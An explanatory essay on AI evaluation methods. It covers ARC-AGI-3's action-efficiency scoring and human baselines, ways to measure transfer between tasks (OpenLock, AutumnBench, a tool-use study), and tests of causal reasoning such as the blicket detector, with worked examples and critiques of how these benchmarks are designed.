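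The designers divided the games into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The public games demonstrate the format. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the fully private games for its competition. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, partly because ARC Prize believes developers trained models on close imitations of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

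### Turning actions into a score

A game that is hard to win by random play may still be winnable by long, systematic search. The two leading entries in the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview competition explored as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The final evaluation allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

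The full version instead uses *relative human action efficiency*, which compares the agent's action count with a human baseline on every level. Under the rules in force in November 2026, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for one level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and the score for a game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

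- $l$ is the number of the level, which is also its weight, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1.
- $h_l$ is the human baseline, a number of actions.
- $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took, including those it spent exploring.
- $n$ is the number of levels in the game, and $k$ is the number the agent completed.

The first fraction in $E$ is a ceiling, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games.

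Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game.

| Level (and weight) | Agent's actions as a multiple of the baseline | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 5 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 15** | | | **2.89** |

The game score is 2.89/15, or about 19%, well below the ceiling of 10/15. This percentage could mislead readers, because the agent finished 80% of the levels and never took more than two and a half times as many actions as people.

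The formula printed in the April 2026 version of the technical report instead caps the ratio $h_l/a_l$ at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%. This looks like a mistake, because the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which tests another agent on the public games, uses that maximum too. An agent that uses far fewer actions than people on the first four of five levels but twice as many on the last would score 85% under the documented rule and 96.5% under the printed formula.

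The cap also lets an agent score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a 100% score means an AI has matched or beaten the baseline on all of them. For example, an agent that scores 1.15 on the first four of five levels could take about 20% more actions than people on the fifth and still get 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that takes five times as many actions as the human median on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. The effect on that level's score is small, but levels come in a fixed order, so if the stop ends the game, the agent also loses every later level. In that case, an agent that would need six times the human actions on level 2 of five and match people on the rest would score 7% with the limit and 87% without it.

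### Which person is the yardstick

ARC Prize bases its human baseline only on first attempts. The fewest possible actions would be an unfair baseline for a newcomer, who has to use some actions to find out the rules. ARC Prize could not use data from the many people who played online because some might have played anonymously before logging in, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

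At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced it with the median player on each level and raised the level cap from 100% to 115%. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible, however well the person played afterwards, so luck could dominate the result when the baseline was close to the best human performance. The old cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

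The change can greatly affect an agent's score on a single level. Suppose eight people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 44, 60 and 90 actions. The old baseline is 24. The new one is 40, because with an even number of players ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two. An agent that needs 48 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 69% under the new one.

The easier baseline made little difference to the models available at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that every leading model had scored below 1%. The revised technical report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. These models finished so few levels that an easier baseline could hardly help them. ARC Prize put the overall effect at half a percentage point for both humans and AI, but three of the four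 models scored below 0.5% after the change, so they must have gained less. The figure seems too small for people, since the player who took 40 actions in the example above would go from 36% to 100%.

On the hardest levels, the new rule sometimes changes nothing, because when only two or three people complete a level, the slower middle player is also the second-best player. This happens on the last level of five of the 25 public games.

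The median also covers only people who completed the level. In the public game ft09, eight of ten players completed level 1 but only four completed level 6. The baseline for level 6, which has the greatest weight, therefore comes from the more successful players. *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, makes this criticism and roughly estimates from the published graphs that average people would score 40% to 80%. The criticism is sound, because the human figure in "Humans 100%, AI below 1%" is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. ARC Prize could settle the matter by scoring every human attempt with the formula it uses for models. It has published such scores for the game re86, and others could calculate many more from the 342 public replays.

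### Why the efficiency is squared

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Without squaring, the first agent would earn half the credit. ARC Prize considered this too generous and wanted a bigger gap in score between nearly human play and much less efficient play.

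The disadvantage is that the score barely distinguishes weak agents from one another. An agent that takes five times as many actions as a human scores 4% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, a gap of only three points although the first is twice as efficient. momom2 objects that this makes the measure close to a yes-or-no test of matching strong human players. This is a serious fault for tracking gradual progress, but publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would largely fix it.

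For stronger agents, squaring matters less than one might expect. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an agent that completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. It matched or beat the human baseline on two-thirds of them but scored only 59.4%. Much of the loss must come from the 40 levels it did not finish, since unfinished levels are always the last and most heavily weighted in a game. ARC Prize saw a similar pattern in leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. It had expected the gap in action efficiency between people and machines to last longer.

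The 1.15 cap hides differences among the most efficient agents. An agent that uses half as many actions as the human baseline scores the same as one that uses 10% fewer. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

### What a count of actions leaves out

Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. An agent can reason for an hour or run thousands of lines of code between two moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize accepts this because it wants to measure how much experience an agent needs, and moves can be counted the same way for people and machines. Agents can cost far more to test than people, though. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game.

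Systems can also use computation in place of experience. SARBLOH writes search routines in Python and then submits a whole path of moves at once, so the steps it tries in its own code do not count as moves. People plan in their heads too, but they can't check thousands of possible paths. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to know. The number of moves matters most when each one is expensive, as in a chemistry experiment, but anyone paying for the computing will also want to know its cost.

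All actions count equally, however risky they are. A careful agent and a reckless one can both finish in 30 actions, even if the reckless one had to restart twice. ARC Prize argues that an agent that takes fewer actions exposes itself to fewer dangers. That may hold on average, but if safety matters, the designer should record losses separately.

Neither side was told that actions count. The prompt's only instruction is to win, and people earned $5 for a solution whether it took 50 moves or 500. With no reason to limit their clicks, people may click freely to see what happens. The baseline therefore partly measures how people tend to play rather than how efficiently they can play, and they might well need fewer actions if they had a reason to save them. A designer could check this by paying some participants to use fewer actions.

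### Four abilities in one number

ARC Prize describes four components of the intelligence it wants to measure: exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting, and planning with execution, but the score does not separate them. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and two agents each take 40, so both score 25%. One works out the rules in five actions but wastes 25 more because it misunderstands the goal. The other sees the goal at once but needs 30 actions to discover what the keys do.

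Perception is a possible fifth component. The designers wanted to test reasoning, and they argue that perception isn't what limits the models. They cite Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. But that harness let the model analyse the game's history with Python code, which could have compensated for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reaches the opposite conclusion, that perception matters more than planning.

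*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. People need fewer steps than AI systems in the original games, but the paper did not find this advantage in the text versions. This suggests that some of the advantage came from the visual and spatial format. The evidence is limited because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and the text versions could not match them exactly.

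Records of play can help separate the components, but a list of moves is often ambiguous. A player who walks into a wall may be testing whether it is solid or may have pressed the wrong key. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports a study in which people thought aloud as they played. The researchers catalogued 354 game mechanisms and recorded when players recognised them, the purpose of each stretch of actions and how players corrected their errors. ARC Prize's human data contain only the actions. Thinking aloud may change how people play, so it is better suited to explaining a score than to setting the baseline.

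A designer can also run the same level several times, varying what the agent is told. If the agent needs far fewer actions when told the goal, it was probably having trouble inferring it. If only a full list of rules helps, the difficulty more likely lies in exploration or modelling. If the agent still struggles when told both the goal and the rules, planning and perception are more likely causes. Each condition needs a fresh copy of the agent, because one that remembers the level no longer needs to explore it.

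## Measuring transfer between tasks

A tester measures transfer by comparing how well an agent does on a new task (the *target*) after practising another task (the *source*) with how well it does without that practice. A tennis player who takes up squash will probably learn faster than someone who has never held a racket, but may also have to unlearn a stiff-wristed swing. When practising the source makes an agent worse at the target, the effect is called *negative transfer*.

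### Comparing two learning curves

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys the usual measures of transfer in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Each measure compares two learning curves on the target task, one with experience from the source task (subscript *S*) and one without (subscript 0).

- *Initial advantage*, or "jumpstart", is the difference in performance before any practice on the target: $p_S(0) - p_0(0)$.
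- *Time to threshold* is how long the agent takes to reach a chosen level. The saving, as a share of the time from scratch, is $(T_0 - T_S)/T_0$.
- *Final performance* is the difference once learning has levelled off: $p_S(\infty) - p_0(\infty)$.
- The *transfer ratio* compares the areas under the two curves, which represent the total reward collected: $(A_S - A_0)/A_0$.

Suppose an agent needs 400 episodes (complete attempts) to reach an 80% success rate on a new task from scratch, but only 100 after training for 500 episodes on a source task. Excluding the source training, the agent needs 75% fewer episodes. Including it, the agent needs 600 episodes instead of 400, which is 50% more. Source training reduces the total once the agent learns a second target task of the same kind, because the two targets then take 500 + 2 × 100 = 700 episodes, compared with 800 from scratch.

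Taylor and Stone would count the time spent training on the source task when a person designs the training to prepare an agent for one particular target task, but not when the agent draws on old knowledge by itself. Most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person to pick the source task, yet left out the time spent training on it. Leaving out this time is usually fair when testing a claim about general intelligence, because a general agent should reuse its experience many times. The tester should still publish results with and without it.

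The measures can also conflict on whether transfer helped. Suppose the practised agent starts at 30% and levels off at 90%, while the agent trained from scratch starts at 5% and eventually reaches 95%. Practice then gives an initial advantage of 25 points but lowers final performance by 5 points. A tester who had chosen a threshold of 95% would report negative transfer from the same data, because the practised agent never reaches it.

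The transfer ratio avoids the choice of threshold but depends on how rewards are defined in the task. If the areas under the learning curves with and without transfer are 1,000 and 500, the ratio is 1. Adding one point to the reward for each of 500 episodes, whatever the agent does, raises the areas to 1,500 and 1,000 and lowers the ratio to 0.5, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, and warn that none of them supports comparisons between different domains.

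### Forward and backward transfer

With more than two tasks, a tester can also ask what later learning does to earlier skills. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, train a model on *T* tasks in order and test it on all of them after each one. *Forward transfer* (FWT) is the effect on tasks the model has not reached yet, and *backward transfer* (BWT) is the effect on tasks it has already learned:

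$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right) \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Here $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*, and $\bar{b}_i$ is an untrained model's accuracy on task *i*. An invented example with three tasks shows how they work.

| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
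| Before any training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After task 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Just before training on task 2, the model scores 0.20 above the untrained baseline on that task, and just before training on task 3 it scores 0.30 above the baseline on that one. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 0.25. By the end of training, the model's score has fallen by 0.20 on task 1 and 0.05 on task 2, so backward transfer is −0.125. Strongly negative backward transfer is also called *catastrophic forgetting*.

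Training a network longer on each task can make it forget earlier tasks more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on 20 tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through the data for each task, average accuracy at the end was 53% and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −0.40. The same kind of network reached 89% after five passes when they shuffled all the tasks together, so it could learn all 20 tasks but forgot earlier ones when trained on them in sequence.

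This version of forward transfer tests the model before it has practised the new task at all. A model that starts at chance but then learns twice as fast would score zero. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses the learning curve instead:

$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^b}{1 - AUC_i^b}$$

$AUC_i$ is the agent's average success rate while it trains on task *i*, and $AUC_i^b$ is the baseline, the same figure for an agent that trains on that task alone. The denominator is the room for improvement over the baseline, so small losses on easy tasks produce large negative values. If the agent's average success rate is 0.8 on each of two tasks with baselines of 0.6 and 0.9, the two values are 0.5 and −1. Their mean is −0.25, although the agent's average success rate over both tasks is higher than the baseline average of 0.75.

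Other papers use the same names for different quantities, so comparing published transfer scores requires checking the formulas first. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware detection, averages accuracy on all tasks the model has not yet trained on and subtracts no baseline. The model in the table would get 0.28, and one that had learned nothing would get 0.10. Because accuracy cannot be negative, this formula cannot show negative transfer. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures forgetting as the drop in performance after training on a task ends, so a positive number is bad. It also includes the last task, which has had no time to be forgotten. The model in the table would get 0.083 instead of −0.125. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists separate definitions of forward transfer for robotic and non-robotic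 environments.

### Running a transfer test

1. **Choose the tasks.** The source and target should share the thing whose transfer is in question, such as a rule that one switch unlocks several others, and as little else as possible. If they also share a control scheme, the agent may gain simply from knowing the controls.
2. **Fix the distance between them.** No standard unit exists, and Chollet's generalisation difficulty is uncomputable. A tester can still list beforehand what will change: names and colours, the numbers in a rule, the order of dependencies, or the whole subject matter.
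3. **Run the controls.** One group starts on the target with no source experience. A second practises an unrelated task for just as long. If both practised groups improve equally, the benefit came from general familiarity with the set-up.
4. **Hold the target out.** Nobody should tune the agent or its harness on the target, because that would be practice on the target itself.
5. **Repeat over task orders.** An easy task may help with a hard one but not the reverse. Three tasks have six possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so in longer sequences the tester has to sample.

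People cannot forget the source task and start again, so human studies need a separate group for each condition. A tester can start every condition from an identical copy of a software agent, which removes individual differences but not randomness in the agent's behaviour.

Comparing a machine's transfer with people's still requires care. Taylor and Stone point out that experience on the source task will hardly help people who are already good at the target task. A machine that improves from very poor to poor on the target task would then appear to transfer better than people do.

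### When no untrained control exists

A model trained on much of the web can't be compared with a no-experience control, which would be an otherwise identical model trained without any material on locks, mazes or chess, for example. Removing the relevant pages and retraining would cost far too much. If the web-trained model solves a new puzzle at once, it may have transferred an abstract idea from distant material, or its training data may have included nearly the same puzzle.

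The practical alternative is to measure the effect of additional experience. The tester takes two copies of the model, gives one the source task and compares both on the target task. This shows how much the extra experience helped, but not how much the original training had already helped. The extra experience must also contain something the model has not already learned, and there are three common ways to arrange that.

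- **Invented rules**, such as a world in which red blocks melt when they touch blue ones. The model cannot have memorised the particular rule, though it may know many of the same form.
- **Renamed variables**, such as random codes in place of street names. These hide the words but leave the structure recognisable.
- **Games released after training.** These rule out exact copies in the training data, provided the developer's cut-off date is reliable, but a new platform game still resembles the old ones.

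All three reduce the overlap but do not measure it, so testers should prefer targets that differ from familiar material in structure as well as wording.

### OpenLock: the same lock with different levers

One of the clearest early transfer experiments used a virtual escape room called OpenLock. The room has seven levers and a locked door, and each attempt allows three actions, typically two levers and then the door. In a *common cause* room, one lever unlocks several others, any of which opens the door. In a *common effect* room, any of several levers unlocks the one lever that opens the door. The player has to find every solution, because a single solution looks the same under both structures.

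In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained agents in rooms with three working levers, then moved them to rooms with four. Some agents kept the same causal structure and others switched to the opposite one, while control agents started in four-lever rooms. This design fixes the distance between the training and test tasks in advance, since the tester knows exactly which part of the causal structure has changed.

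People in the original 2018 study got 30 attempts per room and saw each room once. The reinforcement learners learned nothing useful under those conditions, so Edmonds and colleagues allowed them 700 attempts per room and 200 rounds through the six training rooms, or up to 840,000 attempts in all. Several learned to open the locks, but training on three-lever rooms made nearly all of them worse on four-lever rooms than agents without that training. The only exception was the A2C algorithm in common cause rooms.

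Edmonds and colleagues also built an agent that did transfer, with results close to the human ones. It had a built-in catalogue of possible structures, including common cause and common effect, and only had to work out which applied. This shows how useful the right categories are, but not that the agent could discover them. The human players also had a lifetime of experience with doors and locks, so the missing control for prior knowledge is a problem for human studies as well.

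The reinforcement learners may also have failed because six practice rooms are too few. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which practised on a vast range of automatically generated tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects touch. On held-out tasks, its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, but it kept its memory between trials and improved over a handful of them about as fast as people did. Improvement between trials of one task is ordinary learning. The agent learned quickly because it had transferred a way of exploring from the practice tasks, which took an enormous amount of source training.

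### Language models in the same room

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenLock with four language models from late 2025. In the transfer condition, the prompt contained all three solutions to an earlier room with the same structure but a different layout. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to find all three solutions in the new room, alongside the human results from 2018.

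| | Without earlier solutions or practice | With them | Change in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10.5% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. Part of the gap between them arises because finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, which limits the room for improvement. Counting only the attempts above that minimum, people improved by 39% and Gemini by 29%.

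People and models differed more clearly in when practice helped. Practised people found their first solution sooner, after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but no model did so reliably. Gemini's gain came at the second solution, which took 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract structure into a new room, while models have to find one solution there before they can use what they know. They call this difference qualitative and argue that more scale or data would not remove it.

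The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The people had played earlier rooms, whereas the models had only read a list of solutions. In the version that Edmonds and colleagues describe, the working levers are always grey and the dummies white. A practised player who notices this can ignore the dummies from the first attempt without knowing anything about causal structure. The models probably had no chance to learn the colour rule, because the published example of a solution from their prompts identifies levers only by position. A fairer test would let the models play the earlier rooms and would change the lever colours for both people and models.

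### Free exploration followed by a different task

An agent can also gain its source experience by exploring without a goal. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest, a two-phase procedure. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment without rewards for any length of time and can reset it whenever needed. It is told what type of test will follow, but not the details. In the second phase, it is given a task with a definite goal in the same environment or an altered version of it. Because the first phase has no goal, the agent has no winning sequence of moves to memorise for the second.

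Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim. Each world has three tests, 129 in total.

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent sees a partly hidden recording and chooses which of six options completes its last frame.
- In *change detection*, one of the rules changes during play, and the agent has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
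- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without the reset button.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and all three types of test. Twenty people tried each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score, on the grounds that many paid online participants make little effort. If only five of the 20 solve a planning problem, the human score for it is 100%. Each model tried each problem once. The comparison therefore shows that good human players beat these models, but it doesn't show how typical players would compare, and it is weak evidence about models released since.

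The exploration records are more informative than the totals. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result or change one detail. The models did this far less. Some models also detected during the test that their observations contradicted a rule they had inferred earlier, but still answered according to the old rule.

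AutumnBench has no group that takes the tests without exploring first, so its scores combine transfer with whatever the agent works out during the test. That group would be easy to add, and another could watch a recording of someone else's exploration before taking the test. If a model did well after watching a person explore but badly after exploring by itself, it would be weak at choosing experiments rather than at learning from them.

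### New tools and new subjects

A study of tool use comes closer to a full transfer test because it has a usable control. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 software tools, such as one that finds a place's name from its phone number. They replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so the model could not answer from memory. They trained one copy to imitate correct examples and another by reinforcement learning, and kept the original model as the control. They then changed the tools or the subject and tested all three models on 880 questions.

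| Test condition | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| A tool's name replaced by a random code (average of three tools) | 22% | 65% | 86% |
| Adult tickets cost 0.1 times the full price instead of 0.5 | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| Same tool structure, but for medical registration | 27% | 59% | 88% |
| Order of dependencies between tools reversed | 20% | 40% | 44% |

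Lv and colleagues report how much accuracy each model keeps after a change, but its advantage over the original model matters more for measuring transfer. In the medical tests, reinforcement learning gave an advantage of 61 percentage points, almost the same as the 62 points on the original questions. Imitation's advantage fell from 53 points to 32, so only about 60% of it carried over.

Each tool in the medical registration test corresponds to one of the map tools, and the links between them are the same, although the subject seems distant. Reversing the dependencies keeps the original subject but changes which piece of information the model must look up first. Both trained models did much worse on this test, often following the old order even though the instructions gave the new one. Judging distance by subject matter would therefore have ranked the two tests in the wrong order.

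The control also shows negative transfer that the retained-accuracy figures do not reveal. With the dependencies reversed, the copy trained by imitation scored between 13% and 17% at three earlier stages of training, while the original model scored 20%, so training on the old order was worse than no training at those stages. By the final stage the same copy had reached 40%, so whether transfer was negative or positive depended on when the researchers stopped training. These results come from one small model and a narrow set of tasks, and larger models may well perform better with a reversed order.

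### What survives when the context is cleared

The experiments above differ in where they keep what the agent has learned. In the language-model version of OpenLock and in AutumnBench, it stays in the model's *context*, the text the model can see while it works, and is lost when the context is cleared. In the tool-use study, training changed the model's weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation. The harness could also save notes to a file and show them to the model next time.

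A system that is supposed to accumulate experience over months needs more than transfer within one context. A tester can use four conditions, shown here with invented results, to separate this kind of transfer from transfer that persists across contexts.

| Condition | Attempts needed on the target |
|---|---|
| No source task | 40 |
| Source task in the same context | 20 |
| Source task, then context cleared and nothing saved | 40 |
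| Source task, then context cleared but notes kept | 30 |

Within one context, doing the source task first saves 20 attempts. With notes, it saves 10, half as many. The third condition checks for leaks. A model with fixed weights and no notes cannot remember the source task, so any clear difference from the first condition means that information has leaked, for example through a file the agent left behind. If people wrote the notes or adapted the harness to the source games by hand, some of the transfer comes from their work.

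To check that transfer lasts, the tester should also clear the agent's context after it has learned the target task and retest it on the source task. New training can overwrite old skills and new notes can displace useful ones, and a high score on the target task alone would not reveal either problem.

The same distinction affects comparisons with people, who cannot clear their context between games. ARC-AGI-3's human testers attempted about six games each on average, so some of them probably got better at working out unfamiliar games during their session, and the human baseline includes any such improvement. A model that starts every game with an empty context gets no such practice. ARC Prize could estimate this effect by comparing how many actions people needed in their earlier and later games, as long as different people played the games in different orders.

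## Measuring causal reasoning by letting the agent experiment

In OpenLock, players could find out what a lever did only by pulling it. Several newer tests make this kind of discovery the whole task. The agent gets an unfamiliar system and has to work out what causes what by changing parts of it. These tests depend on the difference between watching a system and changing it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

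Countries that eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the likely explanation that wealth increases both. The version below adds research spending and uses invented numbers.

chocolate ← wealth → research spending → laureates

A *structural causal model* consists of a graph like this one and an equation for each variable that says how it depends on its direct causes:

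$$C = 2W + U_C \qquad R = W + U_R \qquad N = 3R + U_N$$

Here $W$ is wealth, $C$ chocolate, $R$ research spending and $N$ laureates. The $U$ terms cover everything else that affects a variable, such as a national taste for sweets, and average to zero. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about such a system.

- *Observation*: how many laureates does a country have if it happens to eat 6 units of chocolate? The notation is $P(N \mid C=6)$, the probability of each value of $N$ given that $C$ is 6. Such a country is probably rich, so it probably has many.
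- *Intervention*: how many would it have if somebody made it eat 6 units? This is $P(N \mid do(C=6))$. The *do* replaces the equation for $C$ with $C=6$ and leaves the others alone. Chocolate doesn't appear in the equation for $R$ or $N$, so forcing people to eat it produces no laureates.
- *Counterfactual*: how many laureates would one particular country have had if it had been richer? Suppose it has $W=2$, $R=3$ and $N=10$. The equations imply that its $U_R$ and $U_N$ are both 1. Keeping those values and setting $W$ to 3 gives $R=4$ and $N=13$. The average country at that level of wealth would have only 9.

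Experiments can also mislead. Raising wealth by one unit produces three more laureates, which is the *total effect* of wealth. The *direct effect* is zero, because extra wealth does not change $N$ if the experimenter holds research spending fixed. Finding direct causes by experiment generally requires *controlled* experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed.

Without experiments, the graph would remain uncertain however many countries the data covered. If the equations are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, four graphs fit the data equally well. In one of them, laureates attract research money, research creates wealth and wealth increases chocolate consumption. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) explain in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* that an agent needs interventions or extra assumptions to choose between such graphs. Here, a single experiment on wealth would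 identify the true graph, because it is the only one in which all three other variables respond. An experiment on chocolate would leave three candidates, because no other variable responds in any of them. The experiments an agent picks are therefore evidence about how well it reasons.

### The "causal parrot" objection

A language model can answer the chocolate question correctly without any of this reasoning, because people have already written about the question. Zečević and colleagues call a model that only repeats causal facts from its training text a "causal parrot". A scientist might infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements on many mountains, whereas a model can learn it from Wikipedia. The model can pick up false claims from other pages in the same way.

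Some experiments support this suspicion. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews work on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that describes correlations in words and tests which causal conclusions a model draws. Seventeen models of GPT-4's generation did little better than chance. Models trained on such questions did well until researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the text. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh instead use questions whose causal structure contradicts common sense or makes no sense at all. Memory helps little with these questions, but they still supply the evidence, so they don't test whether the model would know what evidence to collect.

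The objection is stronger against written tests than against the models. Zečević and colleagues argue that language models cannot be causal, citing a theorem that purely observational data cannot settle causal questions without further assumptions. But they recognise a loophole, which is that text contains the results of other people's experiments. They also accept that, for any given question, it doesn't matter where a model got the right causal fact. And the theorem does not cover an agent that can run its own experiments. A tester can avoid most of the dispute by putting the model in a small world that nobody has written about.

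### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists have used such a world, the *blicket detector*, since 2000. It is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. The player has to find out which objects are blickets by trying them on the machine. Depending on the rule, the machine lights up when *any* blicket is on it or only when *all* of them are.

Each of the four objects either is or isn't a blicket, so there are 16 possible sets of blickets. With two possible rules, that makes 32 hypotheses.

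- Under "any of", the machine lights if A is a blicket, which is true in 8 of the 16 sets.
- Under "all of", it lights if no blicket is missing. That is true if A is the only blicket, and also if there are no blickets at all, because then none can be missing. This makes 2 of the 16 sets.

So 10 hypotheses remain if the machine lights and 22 if it doesn't. One *bit* of information halves the number of hypotheses, so the two results are worth

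$$\log_2\frac{32}{10} = 1.68 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{32}{22} = 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

If all 32 hypotheses are equally likely, this test yields 0.90 bits on average. Trying two objects together is slightly better, because the machine lights up under half the hypotheses and either result gives exactly one bit. Trying all four first is a poor choice that yields only 0.20 bits on average, since the machine lights up under 31 of the 32 hypotheses. These averages are a better basis for scoring the player's choices than the bits actually gained, which depend partly on luck.

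GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the puzzle into a text game for language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. For comparison, they wrote a program that always chooses the test with the highest expected gain. The program solved every game, including those with eight objects and 512 hypotheses. The language models explored much less efficiently, and some did worse than random play at times.

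### Adults and models at the same machine

For *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave the four-object puzzle to 306 adults and six language models. Two of the objects were always blickets, which the researchers renamed "nexioms" to make the puzzle less familiar. The models and 102 of the adults chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. The table shows how often each identified both the right objects and the right rule.

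| | "Any of" rule | "All of" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below "top" humans under the "all of" rule, but no model could have beaten top humans, because the paper defines them as people who got everything right. The model percentages are less precise than 24 trials per rule would suggest, because those trials were six arrangements repeated four times.

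Everyone found "all of" harder, and adults who chose their own tests ran an average of 9.6 tests under that rule, compared with 6.4 under "any of". Samiei and colleagues attribute this to greater ambiguity in the "all of" case, but the difficulty more likely comes from the habit of starting with single objects. The two rules are mirror images, because a set of objects lights an "any of" machine exactly when the remaining objects fail to light an "all of" machine with the same blickets. If A and B are the blickets, testing each object alone solves the "any of" puzzle, but under "all of" the machine never lights and 12 hypotheses remain. A player who started with all the objects and took away one at a time would find "all of" easier. The program that GX-Chen and colleagues wrote fits this explanation, since it solved both kinds of puzzle in about the same number of steps.

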